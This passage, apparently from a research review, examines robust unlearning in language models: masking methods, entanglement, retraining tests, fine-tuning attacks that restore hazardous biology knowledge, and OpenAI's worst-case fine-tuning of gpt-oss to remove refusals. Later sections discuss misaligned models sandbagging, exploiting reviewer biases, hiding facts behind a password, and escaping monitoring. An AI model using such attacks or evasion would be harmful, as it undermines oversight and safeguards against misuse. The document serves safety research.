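Their evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. They split each run at the point where the retain loss passed 100.1% of its starting value. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, but it did not raise WMDP accuracy above its level at that point. Running their own method, CIR, until the loss had risen 1% added very little robustness.

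The pattern is striking, but the threshold needs testing on new runs, because Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error as the highest value at which the pattern held. They also use it to explain Deeb and Roger's poor results, saying that Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% rise in retain loss. Deeb and Roger actually allowed a 5% fall in accuracy, which isn't on the same scale as a rise in loss. The explanation may still be right, since a 5% fall in accuracy probably reflects much more damage than a 0.1% rise in loss.

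### When forget and retain knowledge overlap

Researchers call the underlying problem entanglement, which means that the model uses the same weights for what it should forget and what it should keep. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested whether it makes unlearning harder. They worked with image classifiers and measured entanglement in the activations just before the final layer, where each picture is a point in space:

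ES = (spread of the retain points + spread of the forget points) / ½(d_R² + d_F²)

The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its points from the set's mean. d_R and d_F are the distances of the two sets' means from the mean of all the points. The score is high when both sets are widely spread and their means are close together.

To get forget sets with different scores, they sorted the training pictures by distance from the overall centre and took 3,000 at a time from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the three sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then rated each unlearned model with a "tug-of-war" score:

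ToW = (1 − Δ_forget) · (1 − Δ_retain) · (1 − Δ_test)

Each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the reference model. A model that is off by 10 points on the forget set and 5 points on each of the other two sets scores 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.81.

Every method did worse on the highly entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that train the model to give forgotten pictures a wrong label did worst. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model also learns to give that wrong label to retained pictures close to the forgotten ones. They also found that most methods had more trouble with pictures the original model had memorized, but the relabelling methods did better on those.

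The experiment is limited evidence about robust unlearning because it included no retraining, so a model could score well and still contain hidden knowledge. Pictures at different distances from the centre also probably differ in other ways, such as how typical they are, so entanglement may not account for the whole effect.

Sondej and Yang computed the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in a 1-billion-parameter Llama language model and compared its direction with the changes that would unlearn other sentences. The table shows the overlap as a percentage, where 100% means the same direction.

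| Sentence | Overlap with unlearning the Paris fact |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8% |

By this measure, unlearning the English sentence about France would harm a fact about Spain more than it would harm the same fact about France in any other language tested, so the unlearning is both too broad and too narrow. The percentages compare directions only at the start of unlearning and don't measure how many questions about Madrid the model would get wrong at the end.

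### Disruption masking

Most methods damage the retained knowledge first and then train on the retain set to repair it. Sondej and Yang argue that this is a bad bargain, because pretraining has already tuned the weights at great expense and a short repair can't find everything that broke. Disruption masking, the main idea in MUDMAN, tries to prevent the damage. Each weight has an unlearning gradient g_u and a retain gradient g_r, and the weight changes only if the two have the same sign:

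update = g_u if sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), otherwise 0

A small step of size η changes the retain loss by about −η times the sum of g_u · g_r over all the weights. Masking updates only the weights where this product is positive, so a small enough step can't raise the retain loss. Suppose three weights have unlearning gradients (g_u) of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and retain gradients (g_r) of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Masking freezes the second weight, and moving the other two lowers the retain loss slightly. In practice, g_r is a running average over recent batches of retain text, because the gradient from one batch would protect little beyond that batch.

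MUDMAN also computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that has been relearning the forget set. This is meant to reactivate dormant knowledge that gradients would otherwise miss. It also keeps the unlearning steps at a constant size, because the gradients shrink as unlearning proceeds.

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three models with between 14 million and about 1 billion parameters. One task was to forget how to write Python while keeping ordinary English, and another was to forget molecular biology. They ran hundreds of trials for each method, rejected any that exceeded the retain budget, and scored the rest after a fixed amount of retraining. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, the tamper-resistant training method, but they left out TAR's first step. When they removed one part of MUDMAN at a time, removing masking worsened the results most, and masking accounted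 for most of the lead over TAR. The other two parts didn't help in every setting.

In a public discussion, one critic objected that too few curves showed the effect of continued retraining, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from stopping retraining too early. The critic also thought the fall in WMDP accuracy was small for a model whose loss on biology text had risen so much. The developers agreed that the fall was disappointing and blamed a lack of selectivity and biology texts that had little in common with the test questions. They promised relearning curves and a design like Deeb and Roger's, with separate facts for retraining and testing, so that retraining could run until it stopped helping.

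As promised, the CIR experiments used longer retraining, with 100 passes. CIR held up far better than its rivals, even with a budget of 0.1% against their 3%. At 0.1%, the best rival had lowered accuracy by only one point. But CIR replaces disruption masking with a different technique, so the results answer the critic's objection for the research programme but leave open how MUDMAN itself would do under longer retraining.

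Sondej and Yang stopped masking single weights because it allowed too much damage. They made a model unlearn the Paris fact and used the sentence about Rome to decide which weights to protect. They then compared the remaining update's harm to the Madrid fact with its effect on the intended target, a rewording of the Paris fact. The harm was 33% of the intended effect when they masked single weights and 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix.

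The difference arises because the update to a weight matrix is a product of incoming activations and outgoing gradients, so harm shows up as stripes along rows and columns. Within a stripe, the weights affected differ from one fact to the next, so the Rome sentence can't be used to find all the weights that matter for Madrid.

### A bound on the damage from one step

Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) use geometry to protect the retain set in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*. They start from min-max unlearning, in which an adversary first shifts the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. The training step then lowers the retain loss measured at the shifted point.

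Trouble arises when the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between them, the adversary's shift raises the retain loss by about

ρ · ‖g_r‖ · cos θ

The retain step then has to undo this. Cai and colleagues call cos θ the coupling, and it measures shared weights more directly than the Entanglement Score does. The coupling was positive in every setting they measured. It was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, and high when the classifier had to forget random pictures or a language model had to forget the invented authors in TOFU.

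Their method, Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning (ROSU), subtracts from g_f the part that lies along g_r and shifts the weights only along what is left. That shift is at right angles to the retain gradient, so it doesn't change the retain loss to a first approximation. Only curvature can still change it, and they prove that

|retain loss after the shift − retain loss before| ≤ ½ · M · ρ²

where M is the greatest curvature of the retain loss along the way. Halving the shift cuts the bound to a quarter. To take invented numbers, let M be 10, ρ be 0.01, ‖g_r‖ be 1 and cos θ be 0.5. The ordinary shift raises the retain loss by about 0.005, while ROSU's shift can change it by at most 0.0005.

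With this protection, a shift of the same length raises the forget loss only sin θ times as much, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At a coupling (cos θ) of 0.3, this factor is 0.95, so the protection barely slows unlearning. At 0.9 it is 0.44, and when the two gradients are parallel it is zero, so no protected shift raises the forget loss.

The next table compares ROSU with UAM, the earlier min-max method. Each figure is the sum of the differences from a reference model in retain, forget and test accuracy, in percentage points, so lower is better.

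| Task | Coupling | UAM | ROSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forget one class | Low | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, forget random pictures | High | 2.43 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, forget one class | Low | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, forget random pictures | High | 2.54 | 0.67 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that ROSU helps most when coupling is high. ROSU did reduce error more in absolute terms when coupling was high, but UAM's error was also higher in that case. As a share of UAM's error, the reduction on CIFAR-100 was larger for the low-coupling task (90%) than for the high-coupling task (74%).

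TOFU, where coupling is high, allows a good comparison of ROSU and UAM because both removed the same amount of memorized text by the benchmark's own score. ROSU kept a utility score of 0.82, and UAM kept 0.57. On WMDP, ROSU and UAM were close, scoring 28.9% and 29.3% on the biology questions, and 57.0% and 56.4% on MMLU.

The main experiments don't include brief retraining, so ROSU may just be a gentler way of hiding knowledge. The bound can't rule this out because it covers only retain loss. It also covers only a single shift, and small changes can add up over a whole run.

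### What an average retain loss misses

Every budget described so far limits the average retain loss, which can barely change even when performance on one subject gets much worse. Suppose the retain loss is 2.5 nats and harmless virology, the kind a medical student needs, makes up 1% of the retain text. Under the strict 0.1% budget, the average may rise by 0.0025 nats. If all of that rise comes from virology, the loss there can increase by 0.25 nats without exceeding the budget, which raises perplexity on virology by 28%.

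One would expect unlearning to do the most damage to related knowledge, since unlearning the French capital overlapped ten times as much with the Spanish capital as with the composition of diamond. Selective gradient masking likewise did far more harm to subjects related to biology than to general knowledge.

Tests of retained ability often don't measure harmless knowledge close to the forgotten subject. When unlearning biology, MUDMAN used MMLU as the retain test and removed all its questions on biology and health. This kept the retain test from overlapping with the forget set, but it also meant that the test couldn't detect harm to ordinary medicine. CIR and RepSelect train on retain text from the same field as the forget set, which should help, but they set their limits on damage using general Wikipedia text. RepSelect's MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original model's, but this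 is an average over many subjects and could hide a larger drop in one of them. A separate limit for the nearest harmless subject would be a better safeguard, measured with questions that a specialist in that subject would expect the model to answer.

### Selectivity and its limits

Sondej and Yang think unlearning fails because it isn't selective enough, and that a selective method can unlearn much more aggressively with the same damage to retained abilities. The best evidence for this is RepSelect, which finds the 512 strongest directions in the forget set's weight gradients and weakens each in proportion to its strength before updating the model. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its effect.

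Strong directions are avoided because they aren't specific to the forget set, which fits the account of dominant and minor components in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions in the activations for hazardous biology also carried 36% of the variation in the retain text. They corresponded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", and even "the". Weaker directions responded to details such as the name of a virus strain. Among the directions Sondej and colleagues analysed, the top 50 accounted for 34% of the weight change from retraining. The share was 33–41% for the older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

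The researchers compared RepSelect with five common methods on three models and five datasets, at the same KL budget, and retrained each model for ten passes on separate examples. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect reduced the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did. These ratios somewhat overstate its advantage, because on hazardous biology NPO and RMU had barely begun to unlearn when they hit the budget, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio. The absolute figures are more convincing. On Llama, the probability of the right biology answer was 1.7% after unlearning and peaked at only 3.3% during retraining.

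The opposing view is that some abilities are so entangled with useful ones that no choice of direction can separate them. The sin θ factor in ROSU expresses this exactly for a single step, and the network that could redraw digits it had never seen is an example from filtering. RepSelect's results also suggest this. Two of the five datasets involved tendencies instead of facts, including the tendency to give abusive answers about animals. On that dataset, the unlearned Llama model gave the harmful answers a probability of 12.8% per token, and retraining raised this to 17.8%, only about 13% below the original model.

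Sondej and colleagues argue that a 13% reduction in each token's probability compounds, so a given 50-token answer keeps only 0.1% of its original probability. This defence is reasonable for a fact with one right answer but weaker for a tendency, because a model can be abusive in many different ways, and making one wording unlikely doesn't stop it from using another. The earlier CIR paper anticipated this difficulty. Its central assumption is that common features are irrelevant to the target, which suits rare facts much better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose features appear throughout ordinary text.

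For isolated facts, the evidence favours selective unlearning. CIR and RepSelect have both passed demanding held-out tests with little average damage, although the same small team developed both. It is uncertain whether these methods would work at a larger scale. The CIR experiments unlearned 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts, and Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more. They think the main obstacle is a shortage of good unlearning data, because existing collections consist mostly of harmless text. Entanglement could be a second obstacle. A single strain name is easy to separate from the rest of virology, but thousands of such facts make up much of what a virologist knows, so a method that spares everything common to the field may have less left to remove as more facts are targeted.

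A developer who meets that limit can use distillation, which takes more compute instead of sacrificing more retained ability, or filter the training data, which also removes harmless text. Neither method separates two abilities that depend on the same knowledge.

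## What the measure can support in a safety claim

A developer who removes knowledge from a model usually wants to say that this makes the model safer. How far a retraining test supports this depends on exactly what the developer claims and which people the claim covers.

| Claim | Whom it covers | What a good retraining result contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use: the model does not reveal the knowledge when people use it normally | Users who are not looking for the knowledge | More than the claim needs |
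| Prompting: nobody can get the knowledge out of the model with prompts | Users who try hard but cannot change the weights | Not necessary and not quite sufficient, but useful evidence |
| Weights: nobody can cheaply restore the knowledge by changing the weights | Anyone with a copy of the model | Necessary but not sufficient |

For ordinary use, hiding the knowledge is usually enough, and a developer can check this by asking the model questions. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider it sufficient to suppress the output of copyrighted text under standard conditions. But many customers fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and developers keep training their own models. Singh and colleagues retrained on general knowledge alone and recovered about half of the answers that gradient difference had hidden. If anyone is going to train the model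 further, even a claim about ordinary use needs a test that retrains the model on harmless text.

For hazardous knowledge, Shankar and colleagues want the unlearned model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and they find no method that achieves this. This is the standard used for privacy. It fits a safety claim about the model's weights poorly, because safety work aims to remove an ability rather than to match another model.

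The prompting claim doesn't require removing the knowledge, because refusals and filters can also stop a model from answering. But according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result.

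### Using fine-tuning to predict prompts

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 different 20-token prompts. Failing to find a prompt that elicits the forgotten knowledge is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model can substitute for testing prompts that nobody has tried. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with hazardous biology as the forget set, and saved eight copies of the model during each run. Adding a released TAR model gave them 65 models. They then tried five attacks that use only prompts and six that change the activations or the weights. Each attack had to use the same prompt or change for every question, so that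 it couldn't force the right answer to each one separately.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best copy from each of several methods. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is another unlearning method, and representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
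| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contributed other prompt attacks that it kept secret from the researchers who built the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat those attacks on 60 of the 65 models.

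If brief retraining fails to bring the knowledge back, prompts will probably fail too. The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the company's service, can therefore learn something from retraining it even if no outsider ever will. But a model that resists prompts may not resist retraining. After representation rerouting, fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge, while none of the five prompt attacks raised the model's accuracy by more than two points.

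Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text recovered less knowledge than fine-tuning on biology papers, but their success better predicted how well prompt attacks would work. A tester could fine-tune on biology papers to estimate the worst case and on Wikipedia text to judge which of two models is more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

The count of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models came from the same original and successive copies from one unlearning run resemble each other. The original model is an exception to the pattern, since the best prompt attack raised its accuracy to 75% and the best attack on activations or weights raised it only to 71%. Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

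The same experiments count against the weights claim. The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR resisted the fine-tuning best, but its model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

### Why published weights change the problem

A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls over a model when it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the released models for harm and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. The weights claim also matters for a closed model if someone might steal the weights, or if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

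Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It adds that developers of the leading closed models have recently rated them as "High" risk for biological and cyber misuse and restricted them accordingly. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download models with similar abilities within about a year. Hossain and colleagues point out that changing such a model is also getting cheaper, because newer fine-tuning techniques need little computing power.

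### Roger's case for removing information

Fabien Roger, who designed the held-out test with Aghyad Deeb, argues that removing information from the weights would be worthwhile for closed models too. One reason is that it would help prevent misuse, because a jailbreak can't extract facts that the model no longer contains. Li and colleagues also made this argument.

Roger's more unusual argument is about a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, which might try to escape human control. It would need knowledge to do so, perhaps of how its developer monitors it. Some of this information would be very hard to work out from scratch, so he thinks removing it would probably lower the risk even if the model could reason without leaving a visible trace. A model could rediscover other information with enough thought, but today's models do much of their extended reasoning in writing,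 and a developer who reads that text might notice.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, suggest a model's knowledge of its own situation as a possible target for unlearning. For example, a model that knows the biases of the people who review its answers could exploit those biases to get higher ratings.

Retraining is a suitable test because a misaligned model might deliberately answer questions badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on some of the facts pushes the model to answer similar questions as well as it can, so Roger considers the test on held-out facts relatively resistant to sandbagging. But he doesn't expect removal to work for information that a model can easily rediscover, and the range of such information will grow as models improve. He also doesn't think removal would contain a radically superintelligent system.

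One objection is that removal is unnecessary if the knowledge is hard enough to access. A misaligned model gains nothing from facts it can't retrieve, and it usually can't fine-tune itself on a few examples to recover them. A company could also verify users' identities and give only trusted people access to dangerous material. This would keep the knowledge available to vaccine researchers, whereas removal takes it away from everyone.

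The objection is convincing for the human users of a closed model, as long as the developer controls access well. It fails for open weights because the developer can't control who uses them. It is weak for a misaligned model mainly because hidden knowledge may resurface. The developer would have to show that no prompt or line of reasoning brings the facts back, and repeat this after every round of further training. Removed knowledge would come back only if the new training data taught it.

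Roger also describes how better defences could undermine the test. If developers could make a model resist fine-tuning, they could build one that recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a secret password. People without the password couldn't extract the facts even if they had the weights, so the model would pass a retraining test while still containing every fact. Roger doubts that any defence will resist fine-tuning by someone with full access and decent resources, and if he is right, the test remains usable.

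### Abilities that survive the loss of facts

A retraining test measures stored knowledge, but most safety claims are concerned with what a model can help someone do. Barez and colleagues argue that this difference puts basic limits on unlearning as a safety measure. Their paper surveys other people's work and reports no new experiments, so it gives reasons to expect problems but doesn't measure how often they occur.

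Dual-use knowledge, which serves both good and harmful purposes, is hard even to define as a forget set. A model without a detailed grasp of software vulnerabilities may be less useful to hackers, but it may also fail to notice vulnerabilities in code it writes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the more extreme example of removing all of high-school chemistry to keep a model from helping with chemical weapons, which would probably take away far too much. Retraining can show whether a forget set is gone, but specialists in the subject need to judge whether the developer chose the right one.

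A model may also rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge it still has. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten particular security exploits but can reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. The held-out test can't detect this, because Deeb and Roger deliberately left out everything a model could work out from other facts. To measure reconstruction, testers have to give the unlearned model whole tasks, along with the time and tools to attempt them.

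Finally, the forgotten information can come from outside the model, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues put abstracts in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that even exact unlearning, which matches retraining without the data, doesn't prevent this, and concludes that developers will also need to filter content. A model with web search can find the documents itself. Content filters are a reasonable answer for a closed model, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch them off.

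Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a broader safety approach, and that its most viable use is privacy, where the data to remove is specific and identifiable. It still has some use for safety because having to find the right papers, or wait while a model reconstructs a method, slows an attacker down, but a robust unlearning score doesn't measure that delay.

### OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss

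In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its safety argument relied on fine-tuning but not on any measure of recovered knowledge. OpenAI asked how capable an attacker could make the larger model, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The main threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

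Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, $1 million buys 400,000 hours on the type of chip OpenAI used, about a fifth of the 2.1 million hours it took to train the model.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which lowered its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The score of zero would have supported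 a claim about ordinary use, but it did not show what the weights contained.

The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was too. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned model.

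A robust unlearning score measures how far a model remains from its own past performance after a weak attempt at recovery, while OpenAI measured what a model could do after a strong attempt. A model could get back everything it had forgotten and still pass OpenAI's test if it had never known enough to be dangerous. Another could resist retraining on 64 documents but fail against an attacker with a million-dollar budget. OpenAI's measure is more relevant to a decision about releasing weights. But the result depends on how good the attacking team was, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and used simple tools.

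OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't undergone the same reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. This is weak evidence against filtering, because the models were developed separately and halving a dataset still leaves a lot of material for a model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues got their much stronger results by deleting every document that their strong filter flagged. Wallace and colleagues say that training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made it more capable, but they didn't try this.

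The argument for gpt-oss also worked only because the model wasn't capable enough to reach High, so it won't apply to models that are. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues, and say developers will then need methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning, among other approaches. They also warn that a series of releases could reach it through small increases in capability. A developer whose model would otherwise be above the threshold would need evidence that the dangerous ability is missing and hard to restore, so retraining tests on filtered or unlearned models would become central to the safety argument.

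OpenAI therefore didn't base any of its claim on a robust unlearning score or a recovery rate. That was one company's choice for one release, and other developers may use such scores.

### Official assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unlearning as a targeted way to remove harmful abilities, but warns that current algorithms can lack robustness and can damage other abilities. It is more positive about removing harmful data before training, which it considers useful for producing open-weight models that lack harmful abilities and resist harmful fine-tuning, although filters make mistakes and are hard to apply at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls interventions in the training data an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, but notes that experiments with them are expensive and slow. It suggests that developers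 share their filters, because no developer benefits from having material such as bioweapon protocols in its training data.

Both judgments fit the retraining results, but they aren't independent confirmation. The Singapore document cites O'Brien and colleagues as part of its evidence.

Because individual safeguards fail, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests combining several, such as safety training, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring. For a closed model, unlearning could be one of these safeguards and wouldn't have to be perfect. But anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove every safeguard that runs outside the model, so any remaining protection must be in the weights.

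According to the same report, companies set their own safety thresholds, and most define them by what a model can do. xAI, for example, uses scores on public tests of dangerous abilities. Company frameworks commonly require an evaluation before safeguards are applied and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. A retraining result could contribute to that analysis, but only if someone could translate it into what the model can do. There is no accepted way to convert a loss difference of, say, 0.2 nats into how much the model could help a novice.

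Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote both Che and colleagues' experimental paper and Barez and colleagues' survey. Based on their experiments, Che and colleagues recommend that evaluators change a model's weights and activations as well as its prompts, even when the model will stay closed. Both papers are research, and neither sets a score that a model must reach before release.

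### From 64 documents to millions of tokens

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights with the statement "We have removed this model's knowledge of dangerous virology, and nobody can easily restore it." As evidence, the developer reports a robust unlearning score of 0.40 nats after retraining on 64 forget documents of 500 tokens each, or 32,000 tokens in total. An attacker who collects 32 million tokens has a thousand times as much text.

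The next table uses invented numbers to show how two models with the same score could differ under longer retraining. Each entry is the model's forget loss minus the original model's. Model F only hides the knowledge, while model G has lost nearly all of it.

| Forget text used in retraining | Model F | Model G | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 320,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
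| 3.2 million tokens | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 32 million tokens | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The developer measured only the first row, where F and G look the same. With real models, the difference can also take millions of tokens to become clear, as it did even for the RMU model in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment.

This attacker would need little computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 32 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in just over an hour. Finding good text and working out how to use it would probably take the attacker much more effort.

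Even perfect removal couldn't make the developer's statement true without qualification. The reference model's loss also falls as it trains on more virology text, because enough good text can teach the subject to any capable model. At most, unlearning can make restoring the knowledge take about as much training as teaching it for the first time. To make a defensible claim, the developer therefore has to state the attacker's budget and compare the result with a model that never had the knowledge.

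If the developer of model G ran the longer tests, the statement could read: "After retraining on up to 32 million tokens of virology, model G recovered little more knowledge than a model that had never seen the subject learned from the same retraining." To make any claim about danger, the developer would also have to test the retrained model on practical tasks, as OpenAI did. The 64-document result supports only the statement that one short retraining run, with its settings reported in full, did not bring the knowledge back.
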